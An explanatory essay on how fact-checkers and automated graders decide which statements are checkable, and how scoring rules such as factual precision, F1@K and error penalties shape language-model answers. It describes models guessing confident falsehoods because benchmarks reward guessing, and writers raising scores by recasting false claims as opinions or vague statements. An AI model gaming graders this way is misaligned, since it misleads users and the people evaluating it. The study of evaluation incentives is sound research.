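# Deciding What Counts as a Checkable Claim Before Grading It

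## What makes a claim checkable

Fact-checking means comparing a statement with evidence and giving a verdict on whether it is true. Journalists and charities do it by hand, mostly on what politicians say. Researchers also build programs that do it automatically, often to measure how much of what a language model writes is correct. Before looking at any evidence, a person or program has to decide which statements can be checked, because ordinary text mixes facts with opinions, memories, advice and guesses about the future. Only some of it makes checkable claims, which are statements that available evidence could show to be true or false. Many papers call these "verifiable claims". Zeng, Abumansour and Zubiaga (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey of the field, point out that every later part of a fact-checking system relies on the output of this step.

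Take a notice from an invented company:

> Larkfield Lamps sold 41,200 bicycle lamps in 2025. Our founder thought of the design while cycling home one night in 2009. Ours are the most beautiful lamps on the market. Sales should stay strong in the years ahead. We will sell at least 50,000 lamps in 2027.

The sales figure is checkable because it names a product, a quantity and a year. A checker therefore knows which document to ask for and what number in it would prove the sentence wrong. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to label claims in political speeches, defines a statement as verifiable if it is specific enough to guide a fact-checker's search.

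The founder's memory is harder to classify. The idea either came to her on that ride or it didn't, so the sentence is true or false, but an outsider has nowhere to look it up. Park and Cardie (2014), in *Identifying Appropriate Support for Propositions in Online User Comments*, sorted 9,476 sentences and clauses from public comments on proposed US regulations. They put such statements in a separate class, "verifiable experiential", because the proof may be private or practically impossible to supply. One of their examples is a passenger's complaint that a flight attendant yelled, which nobody can prove unless somebody recorded it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact is stricter. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes the seven-category labelling scheme developed there, under which "I woke up at 7am today" is not checkable because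 no evidence is readily available. The definition in *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2021) is much looser and includes personal testimony among the things that can verify a claim. Read literally, it would accept the founder's own word as proof. The most workable answer is that her memory becomes checkable if a record turns up, such as a dated sketch or an email she sent that night.

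"The most beautiful lamps on the market" is an opinion, and no document could settle it. Rewording an opinion can make it checkable. Ni and colleagues contrast "MIT is a good university" with a version that cites the QS ranking, which a checker can look up. Larkfield's claim could similarly become "our lamps won more design prizes than any other brand's in 2025". Subjective phrasing doesn't by itself make a claim uncheckable. Park and Cardie note that "I believe peanuts do not kill people" is exactly as checkable as the same sentence without "I believe". Many sentences also combine a fact with a judgement. When a governor speaks of "needed projects" such as widening a highway to six lanes, a checker can verify the widening but not the need for it.

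Of the two remaining predictions, only one is checkable. "Sales should stay strong in the years ahead" gives no figure for "strong" and no end date. Larkfield could sell 30,000 lamps next year or 60,000, and its press office could call either result strong. The promise of 50,000 lamps in 2027 has a threshold and a date, so anyone can check it against that year's accounts. Researchers disagree about how to classify predictions. In *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) tell their labellers to count a "verifiable prediction about the future" as a factual claim, whereas Park and Cardie class statements about the future as typically unverifiable, since there is no direct evidence that something will happen. Much of this disagreement is about timing, since nobody can grade the 2027 promise until the accounts for that year are available.

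### Four separate questions

Sorting the sentences in the notice meant asking whether evidence could show whether each one was true or false. People often confuse that question with three others: whether the sentence asserts anything, whether it matters enough to check, and whether it is true.

Some sentences assert nothing. Park and Cardie set aside about 7% of their material for this reason, including "Who is in charge of this?" and "Thanks for allowing me to comment." Opinions do assert something, but researchers differ on whether to call them claims. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024), in *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking*, use "claim" only for a purported fact about the real world, which excludes opinions. In argument mining, a related field that studies how arguments are structured, a claim is whatever point the writer is arguing for, opinion or not. Ni and colleagues found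 that researchers had trained and tested programs on datasets from both fields as if the word meant the same thing in each.

A check-worthy claim is a checkable claim that someone also judges important enough to check, and judging importance causes more trouble. Zeng and colleagues contrast the claim that the government invested more than 10 billion in education with the claim that a friend had coffee this morning. Both are factual, but only the first is likely to be worth a professional's time. Importance usually means importance to the public. *MultiCW* (2026), a multilingual dataset, uses significance, controversy and impact as criteria, and acknowledges that check-worthiness is a continuum that labellers divide into two categories for convenience.

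In practice, labellers give the "check-worthy" label to sentences that nobody could check. In a dataset of tweets, Ni and colleagues found it on an accusation that Democrats and the media were using the coronavirus to scare people. The accusation is politically contentious, but it concerns motives, which evidence can hardly settle. Another tweet in the dataset reported that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown. It was labelled "not check-worthy", though anyone could have confirmed it. Ni and colleagues conclude that check-worthiness and checkability are "perpendicular". Konstantinovskiy and colleagues similarly left importance out of Full Fact's labels because it changes with events, as it did for claims about the EU after the 2016 referendum, and because they thought fact-checkers were best placed to judge it.

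Importance is still worth measuring. Fact-checkers have limited hours, and someone reading an AI-written answer about a drug cares more about the dose than about the year the manufacturer opened. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) applies this idea to grading AI text, on the view that some information is vital to what the user needs. The problem comes from asking about importance and checkability in a single question. ClaimBuster, an early system, defined claims by whether the general public would want to know if the sentence was true or false. A "no" could mean that the sentence is uninteresting or that it can't be checked, and nobody can tell which afterwards.

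Truth, the last of the four, has no bearing on the other three. "Peanuts do not kill people" is false, and Park and Cardie rightly label it verifiable. Larkfield's sales figure would be just as checkable if the company had lied and really sold 12,000 lamps. The form that Alam and colleagues gave their labellers separates most of these questions. Labellers first see only the tweet's text and decide whether it contains a verifiable factual claim. If they answer no, they skip the questions on whether the tweet looks false, interests the public, could do harm or should be checked by a professional.

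### Evidence and dates

Whether a claim is checkable depends on what evidence exists as well as on its wording, and labellers rarely know what evidence exists when they label. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga observe that nobody can tell whether evidence is available until someone has searched for it, so programs that detect claims often don't take availability into account. Park and Cardie leave it out deliberately, counting a proposition as verifiable even if the proof is unavailable. Most labels therefore record whether a claim is checkable in principle, which can differ from whether a particular grader can check it with the sources it has.

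The gap between what is true and what a grader can confirm can be wide enough to reverse a result. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used four automated graders to compare human and AI-written summaries of scientific papers. When the graders could consult only the paper being summarised, the human summaries averaged 0.689 and all five AI models scored higher, between 0.724 and 0.752. When the graders could also search the web, the human summaries came out ahead, although none of the summaries had changed. The human writers had added accurate background for lay readers, which the graders could not confirm without web search.

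A grader also needs to know when a statement was made, and needs evidence from the right period. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues mention "The EU is made up of 27 countries" as an error, since the EU then had 28 members. The same sentence became true when the United Kingdom left in January 2020.

With predictions, it helps to ask exactly what the sentence asserts. "The IFS says that school funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019", another Full Fact example, contains both a forecast and a report that the IFS, a British research institute, made it. A checker could confirm the report on the day it aired but had to wait until 2019 to check the forecast. Park and Cardie allow one exception to their rule about the future, for statements that rest on an organisation's policy, such as "The store will be open this Sunday." That seems too generous, because the policy shows only what the store plans to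 do, and a burst pipe on Saturday could still force it to close. People who write forecasting questions avoid the problem by fixing the evidence and the deadline in advance, in "resolution criteria".

### From text to score

Automated graders of long answers mostly follow one sequence, which *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises as decompose, search, verify. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) divides the first stage into several steps. Its program splits an answer into sentences. A language model then drops sentences with no checkable content, trims those that mix checkable and uncheckable parts, and keeps the rest whole. Next, the model resolves unclear references, so that "We will sell at least 50,000 lamps" becomes "Larkfield Lamps will sell at least 50,000 lamps". If the context does not settle what a sentence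 means, the program discards the whole sentence, even when part of it was clear. Finally, the model breaks the remaining sentences into short claims that make sense when read alone.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses each claim as a Google query, keeps up to ten results, and has a language model judge whether they support the claim. It then adds up the verdicts into a score.

Selection errors are particularly damaging because later steps can't correct them. Suppose a grader is marking the Larkfield notice in 2026 and can find only the company's 2025 accounts, which confirm the sales figure. The notice scores 1 out of 1 if the grader selects only the sales figure, but 1 out of 5 if it selects all five sentences, with a matter of taste and a promise about 2027 both counted as failures. If the sales figure were a lie and the grader had dropped that sentence, no later step would check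 it against the accounts, and the lie wouldn't lower the notice's score.

Opinions that reach grading are usually penalized, because graders count missing evidence against a claim. When human annotators judged 320 claims for Song and colleagues, they found 55% supported by the search results, under 3% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. So "unsupported" usually means that the search found no proof, and a search usually won't find proof of an opinion. Working systems do let non-claims through. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the paper's authors independently reviewed 300 claims that the VERISCORE grader had extracted and scored, and both judged that 24 of them were not claims at all.

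Careless rewriting can do similar harm by dropping context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which someone named John Smith argues for government regulation. A program that extracts "John Smith supports government regulations" may then find evidence that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was accurate. They propose testing for missing context by adding it back and seeing whether the verdict changes.

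A clean list of claims doesn't guarantee correct verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) ran a checker on 293 ready-made claims, which ruled out extraction errors. The checker got 78 wrong, including 56 for which it had complete evidence.

### Precision, recall and alpha

Factual precision is the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports. If a grader extracts 10 claims from an answer and finds support for 8, precision is 0.8. A very short answer can score perfectly on this measure, so graders often add recall, which asks whether the answer contained enough. The grader fixes a number K of supported claims that earns full recall. With K at 16, the 8 supported claims give a recall of 0.5; with K at 8 or below, recall is 1 and cannot rise further. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one:

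2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

Recall in this sense is closer to a quota than to a measure of completeness. Song and colleagues set K at the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Either way, K depends on how much other models wrote, and an answer can reach it without addressing the point the user asked about.

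Precision and recall have a different meaning in the extraction step. Zheng and colleagues calculate them by comparing a program's list of claims with a reference list, regardless of whether the claims are true. If the reference list for the Larkfield notice holds the sales figure and the 2027 promise, a program that returns all five sentences has an extraction precision of 2/5 and a recall of 2/2. A program that returns only the sales figure has a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/2.

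The people who make reference lists disagree, and the common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each answer yes or no on ten items and agree on six, so their observed disagreement is 40%. Because 14 of their 20 answers are "no", two answers drawn at random from the 20 would differ 44.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

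For comparison, three people labelled sentences for Metropolitansky and Larson by whether they contained a factual claim. Their alpha rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, after they talked through their disagreements. A high alpha shows that labellers apply a rule in the same way, but it can't show that the rule is good, because two labellers who both mistake every opinion for a fact would score 1.

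## Why a scoring rule can reward saying little

Even if a grader extracts exactly the checkable claims in an answer and judges each one correctly, a writer can raise the score by telling the reader less. Vague claims are more likely to be true than specific ones, and opinions aren't scored.

### Vaguer claims are safer

Claim A entails claim B if B must be true whenever A is. "Larkfield sold 41,200 bicycle lamps in 2025" entails "Larkfield sold more than 30,000 bicycle lamps in 2025", which entails "Larkfield sold bicycle lamps in 2025". If the company really sold 35,000, the exact figure is wrong but both vaguer claims are still true. In general, when A entails B,

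P(B) = P(A) + P(B is true and A is false)

The last term can't be negative, so B is at least as probable as A.

Suppose a grader awards one point for a true claim and nothing for a false one. The expected score for a claim is then the probability that it is true. Replacing the exact figure with "more than 30,000" never lowers that score and usually raises it. The scores can tie, for instance if the writer has the accounts open and is certain of the number. This matters even if nobody is gaming the grader, because a developer who tests two equally knowledgeable versions of a model and keeps the higher scorer will tend to keep the vaguer one.

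At the extreme, a scoring rule based on factual precision can reward claims that are true of almost anything. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could earn perfect factual precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They also show that a single sentence can yield a chain of claims, each entailed by the one before: Michael Collins was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, he was a command module pilot, he was a pilot. If the writer had mistakenly written 1970, three of the four claims would still be true, and the sentence would score 0.75. Their method counts only one claim from such a chain and gives more weight to informative claims.

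### Opinions drop out of the count

A writer can also remove a claim from the count by replacing it with an opinion that can't be checked. Suppose an answer about Larkfield contains ten checkable claims and eight are supported, so its precision is 0.8. The other two are false: "Larkfield won a national design prize in 2024" and "The lamps run for 400 hours on one charge." If the writer changes them to "Larkfield's designs deserve every prize going" and "The battery life is a joy," only the eight supported claims are counted, and precision rises to 1.0.

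Song and colleagues tell their extraction program to leave out subjective opinions, along with personal experiences, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions. A program with these instructions now finds eight claims in the answer, all supported, so precision rises to 1. If full recall requires ten supported claims, recall stays at 0.8 and F1@K rises from 0.80 to 0.89. The answer is no more informative than before, and readers may still believe in the prize and the long-lasting battery.

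Some of that increase is deserved, since an answer should score better once it stops asserting falsehoods. But deleting the two sentences would also have produced 8 out of 8, so the grader scores an honest deletion no higher than a rewording that still gives the false impression.

Counting every opinion as an unsupported claim would remove the advantage of rewording, but it would also lower the scores of answers that contain legitimate opinions. FACTSCORE and SAFE, two graders older than VERISCORE, came close to this rule because they extracted everything in a text. Song and colleagues object that this "can unfairly penalize models". In their example, a user asks for a simple explanation of why beetroot is red, and the answer compares the pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape and calls it a "special helper" that gives beetroot its beautiful colour. SAFE extracts both statements as claims.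 Because they are two of six items, the answer could probably score no more than 4 out of 6, even if all its chemistry were correct. Fiction would score far lower, since Song and colleagues found only about three verifiable claims per hundred sentences in stories they had GPT-4 write.

The table gives the F1@K score, with K at 10, for four versions of the Larkfield answer.

| Eight supported claims, plus | Opinions left out | Opinions counted as unsupported |
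|---|---|---|
| two false claims | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| the same two claims reworded as opinions | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| nothing | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| two sincere opinions | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Either rule gives the reworded falsehoods and the sincere opinions the same score. Better extraction wouldn't help a grader tell them apart from the finished answer alone, because a writer who sincerely thinks Larkfield deserves every prize may type the same sentence that another writer uses to disguise a false claim.

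### What F1@K corrects

F1@K does correct the advantage that precision gives to short answers. If an answer has S supported claims out of C extracted, its precision P is S / C, its recall R is S / K (but never more than 1), and

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

An answer with 3 supported claims out of 3 has higher precision than one with 12 out of 15, 1 compared with 0.8. But with K at 10, the short answer's recall is only 0.3, so its F1@K is 2 × 1 × 0.3 / 1.3, or about 0.46. The longer answer has full recall and scores 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8, or about 0.89. Most readers would probably also rank the longer answer higher, since it has four times as many supported claims and only three unsupported ones.

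The formula also determines how sure a writer should be before adding another claim. While S is no larger than K, it simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (C + K)

Until an answer has K supported claims, adding a claim that has probability p of being supported raises the expected score only if p is greater than S / (C + K), which is half the current score. For the answer with 3 out of 3, that threshold is about 0.23, so adding a claim with a 25% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. Once an answer has K supported claims, the threshold is higher. At 12 out of 15, another claim needs about an 81% chance of being supported. At 10 out of 10, the score is already 1, so another claim can only lower it. F1@K therefore encourages guessing in answers with fewer than K supported claims and caution in answers that have reached K, although the reader's needs don't change at that point.

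F1@K still gives a perfect score to ten trivially true claims, because it counts claims regardless of how informative they are. It also gives 0 to any answer with no supported claims, whether the answer contains ten falsehoods or only the words "I don't know", so it doesn't penalize a writer who knows nothing about a topic for making things up.

### When abstaining pays

To make abstention worthwhile, a grader has to score it above a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. Someone who has probability p of being right can expect to score

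p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only if p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and any guess with a chance of being right is worth making.

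Conversely, a penalty of L points implies a threshold of L/(1 + L). *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to the SAT, the American college entrance test, which until 2016 deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. The threshold was 20%, the same as the chance of guessing right among five options. A student who could rule out even one option had a 25% chance and was better off guessing.

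A grader can get the same effect by giving t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. Developers also use such schemes as training rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes. But this training can collapse, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026).

### The case that grading causes guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to explain why language models produce hallucinations, which are confident, plausible falsehoods. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

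The paper's explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Checking whether its probability for a statement exceeds a threshold turns the model into a classifier of valid and invalid statements. The paper proves that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two correction terms that are usually small. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document it learned from was accurate.

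Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about such birthdays, but most tests discourage this by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Abstaining then always scores 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with factual errors. The researchers argue that developers end up choosing models that guess because they choose between models and training methods partly on these scores.

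A later version of the work, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives some evidence from two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered nearly everything, getting 20.6% of all the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2%, getting 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. On accuracy, o4-mini scores higher despite making more than three times as many errors. A penalty of only a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

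The ranking therefore depends on the penalty for wrong answers, which most tests don't tell the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric". When they told both models that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Presumably it knew no more than before. Accuracy alone doesn't separate two kinds of change that *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) distinguishes, a change in what a model can do and a change in how sure it has to be before it answers.

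They also tested whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Without a stated rubric, the safeguard cut errors in all four models tested, but it also cut accuracy, in Gemini 3 Pro's case from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated rubric, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. The result at a penalty of zero is weaker evidence than the results at 3 and 9 points, because at zero the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. At 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the question stated the penalty, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. Evidently, stating the rule doesn't ensure that a model follows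 it well.

### Replies to the argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the diagnosis. They argue that a transformer, the kind of network behind these language models, only continues text. Its internal probabilities reflect how well a wording fits the patterns in its training data, so it cannot recognise that it lacks a fact. Rewarding abstention would then teach it to say "I don't know" in certain contexts, but not to recognise when that answer is appropriate. They think only an outside check can eliminate hallucination, and give as an example their own "Licensing Oracle", which compares a proposed answer with a structured store of facts and forces an abstention if the answer fails.

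The GPT-5-mini results count heavily against this. When it was free to abstain, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered nearly everything and was right on 22%. Guessing added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 of wrong ones, so only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right. GPT-5-mini therefore abstains mostly on questions it would have got wrong, which is enough for an error penalty to work, whatever the internal mechanism. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier evidence in the same direction, including that larger models' confidence on multiple-choice questions roughly matches how often they are right. The success of the Licensing Oracle shows that outside checks work where someone has compiled the facts, but it doesn't show that incentives fail.

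Sources also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's 2025 summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, says it is not, because models can abstain. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every input. But the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct one, and "I don't know" would seem to count as a mismatch too, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that some hallucination is unavoidable and that grading makes it worse, which fits the evidence better than either extreme.

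The LessWrong post raises a more awkward question for Kalai and colleagues. If developers train models to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing, why do the leading models hallucinate less as their benchmark scores climb? In the post's tests of the birthday question on newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both answered that they didn't know. DeepSeek's current model still invented dates, but stopped when the question offered "I don't know" as an option. Developers evidently respond to pressures besides accuracy scores. The 2025 paper goes too far when it says that only a change to the scoring of existing benchmarks can solve the problem, and the *Nature* version acknowledges that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. The more modest claim that accuracy scores push towards guessing, and that developers have to work against them, still holds.

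The post suggests another cause, which is that human and automated graders don't know every answer and so sometimes reward a plausible falsehood as correct. An error penalty can't prevent this, because it applies only to errors the grader catches.

In a commentary on the news site ScienceAlert, Wei Xing doubts that better benchmarks would be enough, because users want confident answers and working out how certain an answer is takes more computing power. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested does require extra computation, since it needs two answers and a comparison for every question. Changing only the instructions might require less. *I-CALM* (2026) does this to try to encourage abstention without retraining the model.

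### Opposite failures, and what a better rule needs

Graders can push writers towards vagueness or overconfident detail. The table shows the expected scores for four possible replies from a model that has no information about when Kalai was born, under an exam that accepts only the exact date and under a grader that measures factual precision.

| Reply | Exam | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| "30 September" | 0.003 | 0.003 |
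| "Sometime in autumn" | 0 | about 0.25 |
| "He has a birthday" | 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | no claims to score |

An exam that gives no credit for partial information and deducts nothing for errors rewards inventing a date over admitting to knowing only roughly when something happened. Scoring by precision gives no extra credit for detail, so it favours empty remarks.

An error penalty solves only the exam's problem, which is that guessing is rewarded. Combined with a grader that accepts any true statement, it would make vagueness more attractive, since a higher confidence threshold gives writers more reason to replace "30 September" with "autumn", and "autumn" with something that says almost nothing. If the grader instead treats "sometime in autumn" as an abstention, a model that knows the season gets no credit for telling the user. Kalai and colleagues call their own three categories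 of right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", and they leave open how to score hedges and omitted details.

A better rule would have to pay more for claims that tell the reader more, and charge more when those claims are wrong. Suppose a supported claim earns v points, where v reflects how informative it is, and an unsupported one costs v × t/(1 − t). The expected score is then

v × (p − t) / (1 − t)

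Suppose t is 0.5, the exact Larkfield sales figure is worth 3 points, "more than 30,000" is worth 1, and the writer can give only one of them. A writer who is 80% sure of the exact figure and 95% sure of the vaguer claim can expect 1.8 points for the figure and 0.9 for the vaguer claim, and should give the figure. The vaguer claim becomes the better choice if confidence in the figure falls below 65%. At 60%, for example, the figure's expected score is only 0.6. "Larkfield exists" could be worth nothing, however certain the writer is. Someone has to set these values and the penalty for errors, and both depend on what the reader needs. Kalai and colleagues note, for example, that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

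The grader would also need to decide in advance which questions an answer should settle. If a user asks whether Larkfield has won a design prize, "Larkfield's designs deserve every prize going" should score zero, the same as "I don't know", and a correct yes or no should score more. Writers could then offer opinions but would get no credit for giving one instead of an answer. The grader could still miss a false impression that the opinion gave the user.

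A scoring rule should reward writers for stating how sure they are. One standard method, the Brier score, penalizes a claim by the squared difference between the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A writer who is 70% sure can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, and saying 70% gives the lowest expected penalty. But a writer can state confidence accurately and still say little. As Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that gave only wrong answers and attached 0% confidence to each would be perfectly calibrated. So would a model that said only "Biden is a human" with 100% confidence. Both would receive a Brier penalty of 0, so a rule still has to reward information separately.

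## How far people agree on which claims can be checked

Graders can apply scoring rules only after someone has listed the checkable claims in a text. Researchers test programs that list these claims by comparing their choices with labels from people, so it matters whether people agree on the labels. They mostly agree when a sentence states a figure. They agree less about promises, memories and loosely worded facts, and research groups have written conflicting rules about whether the same kind of sentence is checkable.

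### Labels that include importance

ClaimBuster, the early system that defined claims by public interest, was trained on US presidential debates. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes the full dataset of 23,533 sentences spoken by candidates in general-election debates between 1960 and 2016. Labellers sorted each sentence into one of three classes. About 66% were non-factual, with no factual claim, such as "I think the Head Start program is a great program." About 10% were unimportant factual sentences, with a claim the public wouldn't care about, such as "I am a son of a Methodist minister." About 24% were check-worthy, with a claim people would want checked, such as "When they tried to reduce taxes, he voted against that 127 times."

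These labels keep checkability separate from importance, since adding the two factual classes together gives all the factual sentences, but ClaimBuster's score combines the two. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, trained a classifier on 8,231 of the sentences and ranked sentences by their estimated probability of being check-worthy, so a low score could mean either an opinion or an unimportant fact. About 95 of the 100 highest-ranked debate sentences were check-worthy according to the human labels. But when the classifier had to assign classes, it found 67% of the check-worthy sentences and only 24% of the unimportant factual ones. People also struggled with this boundary, and the most common mistake among the best labellers was to call an unimportant fact check-worthy.

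Hassan and colleagues also compared the scores with journalists' choices in 21 primary debates from the 2016 campaign. Sentences that CNN checked averaged 0.433, against 0.258 for the rest, and the figures for the fact-checking site PolitiFact were almost identical. The score therefore tracks what journalists find interesting, as intended, but the comparison can't show whether the sentences journalists didn't check were uncheckable.

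Full Fact objected to importance as a criterion because it changes with the news and because ranking sentences by it is impractical for live television, which the charity monitors. A yes-or-no label can go on each subtitle as it appears, but nobody knows which sentences will top a ranking until the programme ends. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues also worried about labellers' backgrounds, citing a master's thesis by Vigdis Hanto and Mats Tostrup in which people trained in the natural sciences agreed with one another about check-worthiness more than people from the humanities and medicine did. Ni and colleagues add that a climate scientist may find the dangers of climate change too obvious to check, while a sceptic wants them checked. They also warn that a program trained on what seemed important during the pandemic may miss what becomes important later.

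There is only weak evidence that people agree less about importance than about checkability, as they should if importance is so subjective. Several studies report Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On check-worthiness, *WildClaims* (2025) reports kappas of 0.67 and 0.58 for claims from real chatbot conversations, depending on how a program had extracted them. Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025), in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, found 0.58 among three linguists labelling speeches from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. On checkability, Ni and colleagues found 0.69 for political speeches and 0.58 for tweets about COVID-19, and Park and Cardie found 0.73 for comments on regulations. The ranges overlap, and the texts and labellers differ. A fair test would have the same people label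 the same sentences for each property separately. The better reason for leaving importance out is that whether a claim matters is a separate question from whether it can be checked.

### Full Fact's seven categories

During the 2015 UK election, Full Fact defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked", and volunteers asked a fact-checker when they were unsure. This definition proved too simple as the collection grew. The charity then tried categories such as "trivial" and "implicit", but dropped them because applying them could require a political judgement. One person might find "The NHS is there for everyone" trivial, while another might read it as a statement about the law.

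In the final scheme, volunteers choose what kind of statement a sentence makes, and the researchers then convert that choice into "claim" or "not a claim". The researchers hoped that choosing a category would make volunteers think harder and leave less room for personal bias. The table gives an example of each category, its share of the 4,080 sentences on which a majority of labellers agreed, and how it was classified under two conversions the researchers tried.

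| Category | Example | Share | First conversion | Second conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit." | 3.0% | left out | not a claim |
| Quantity in the past or present | "1 in 4 wait longer than 6 weeks to be seen by a doctor." | 9.9% | claim | claim |
| Correlation or causation | "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility." | 2.6% | not a claim | claim |
| Current laws or rules | "EU residents cannot claim Jobseeker's Allowance" if they have been in the country for six months without finding work | 1.9% | not a claim | claim |
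| Prediction | "school funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019" | 4.4% | left out | claim |
| Other type of claim | "She just lost a parliamentary vote." | 23.3% | not a claim | not a claim |
| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | 54.8% | not a claim | not a claim |

Full Fact recruited 80 volunteers through its newsletter. They gave 28,100 labels to 6,304 sentences from 14 episodes of British political television, and saw the two sentences before each one for context. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46 for the seven categories, 0.70 after the first conversion and 0.53 after the second.

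The alpha of 0.70 measures agreement on whether a sentence gives a quantity, not on whether it can be checked, because the first conversion sets predictions and personal experience aside and counts only quantities as claims. That conversion classes the statement about the tetanus vaccine as a non-claim, although medical evidence can settle it. Full Fact chose the second conversion, despite its lower alpha, because fact-checkers wanted to miss as few claims as possible.

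Even the second conversion treats "other type of claim" as no claim, so a statement that a parliamentary vote was lost doesn't count, though anyone could look it up. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues say they excluded this category because volunteers disagreed a lot about it and because Full Fact seldom writes about the votes, quotations and opinion polls in it. The second reason is a judgment of editorial importance, which the scheme was designed to exclude.

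Volunteers disagreed most often about whether a sentence was "other type of claim" or "not a claim". This pair accounted for 668 of the 1,718 disagreements that the researchers counted, or 39%, and no other pair of categories accounted for more than 129. About nine in ten disagreements involved at least one of these two categories. Volunteers rarely mistook a statistic for a law or a law for a prediction, but they often couldn't agree whether a sentence fitted any specific category. The two alphas differ because 752 of the disagreements are about whether a sentence is a claim under the second conversion, compared with only 189 under the first.

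### A classifier trained on these labels

Full Fact used the labels to train a classifier before large language models took over this work. The classifier turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then applied logistic regression, a standard statistical method. On the two-way task, its F1, which combines precision and recall against the human labels, was 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the best version of ClaimBuster's method, retrained on the same data.

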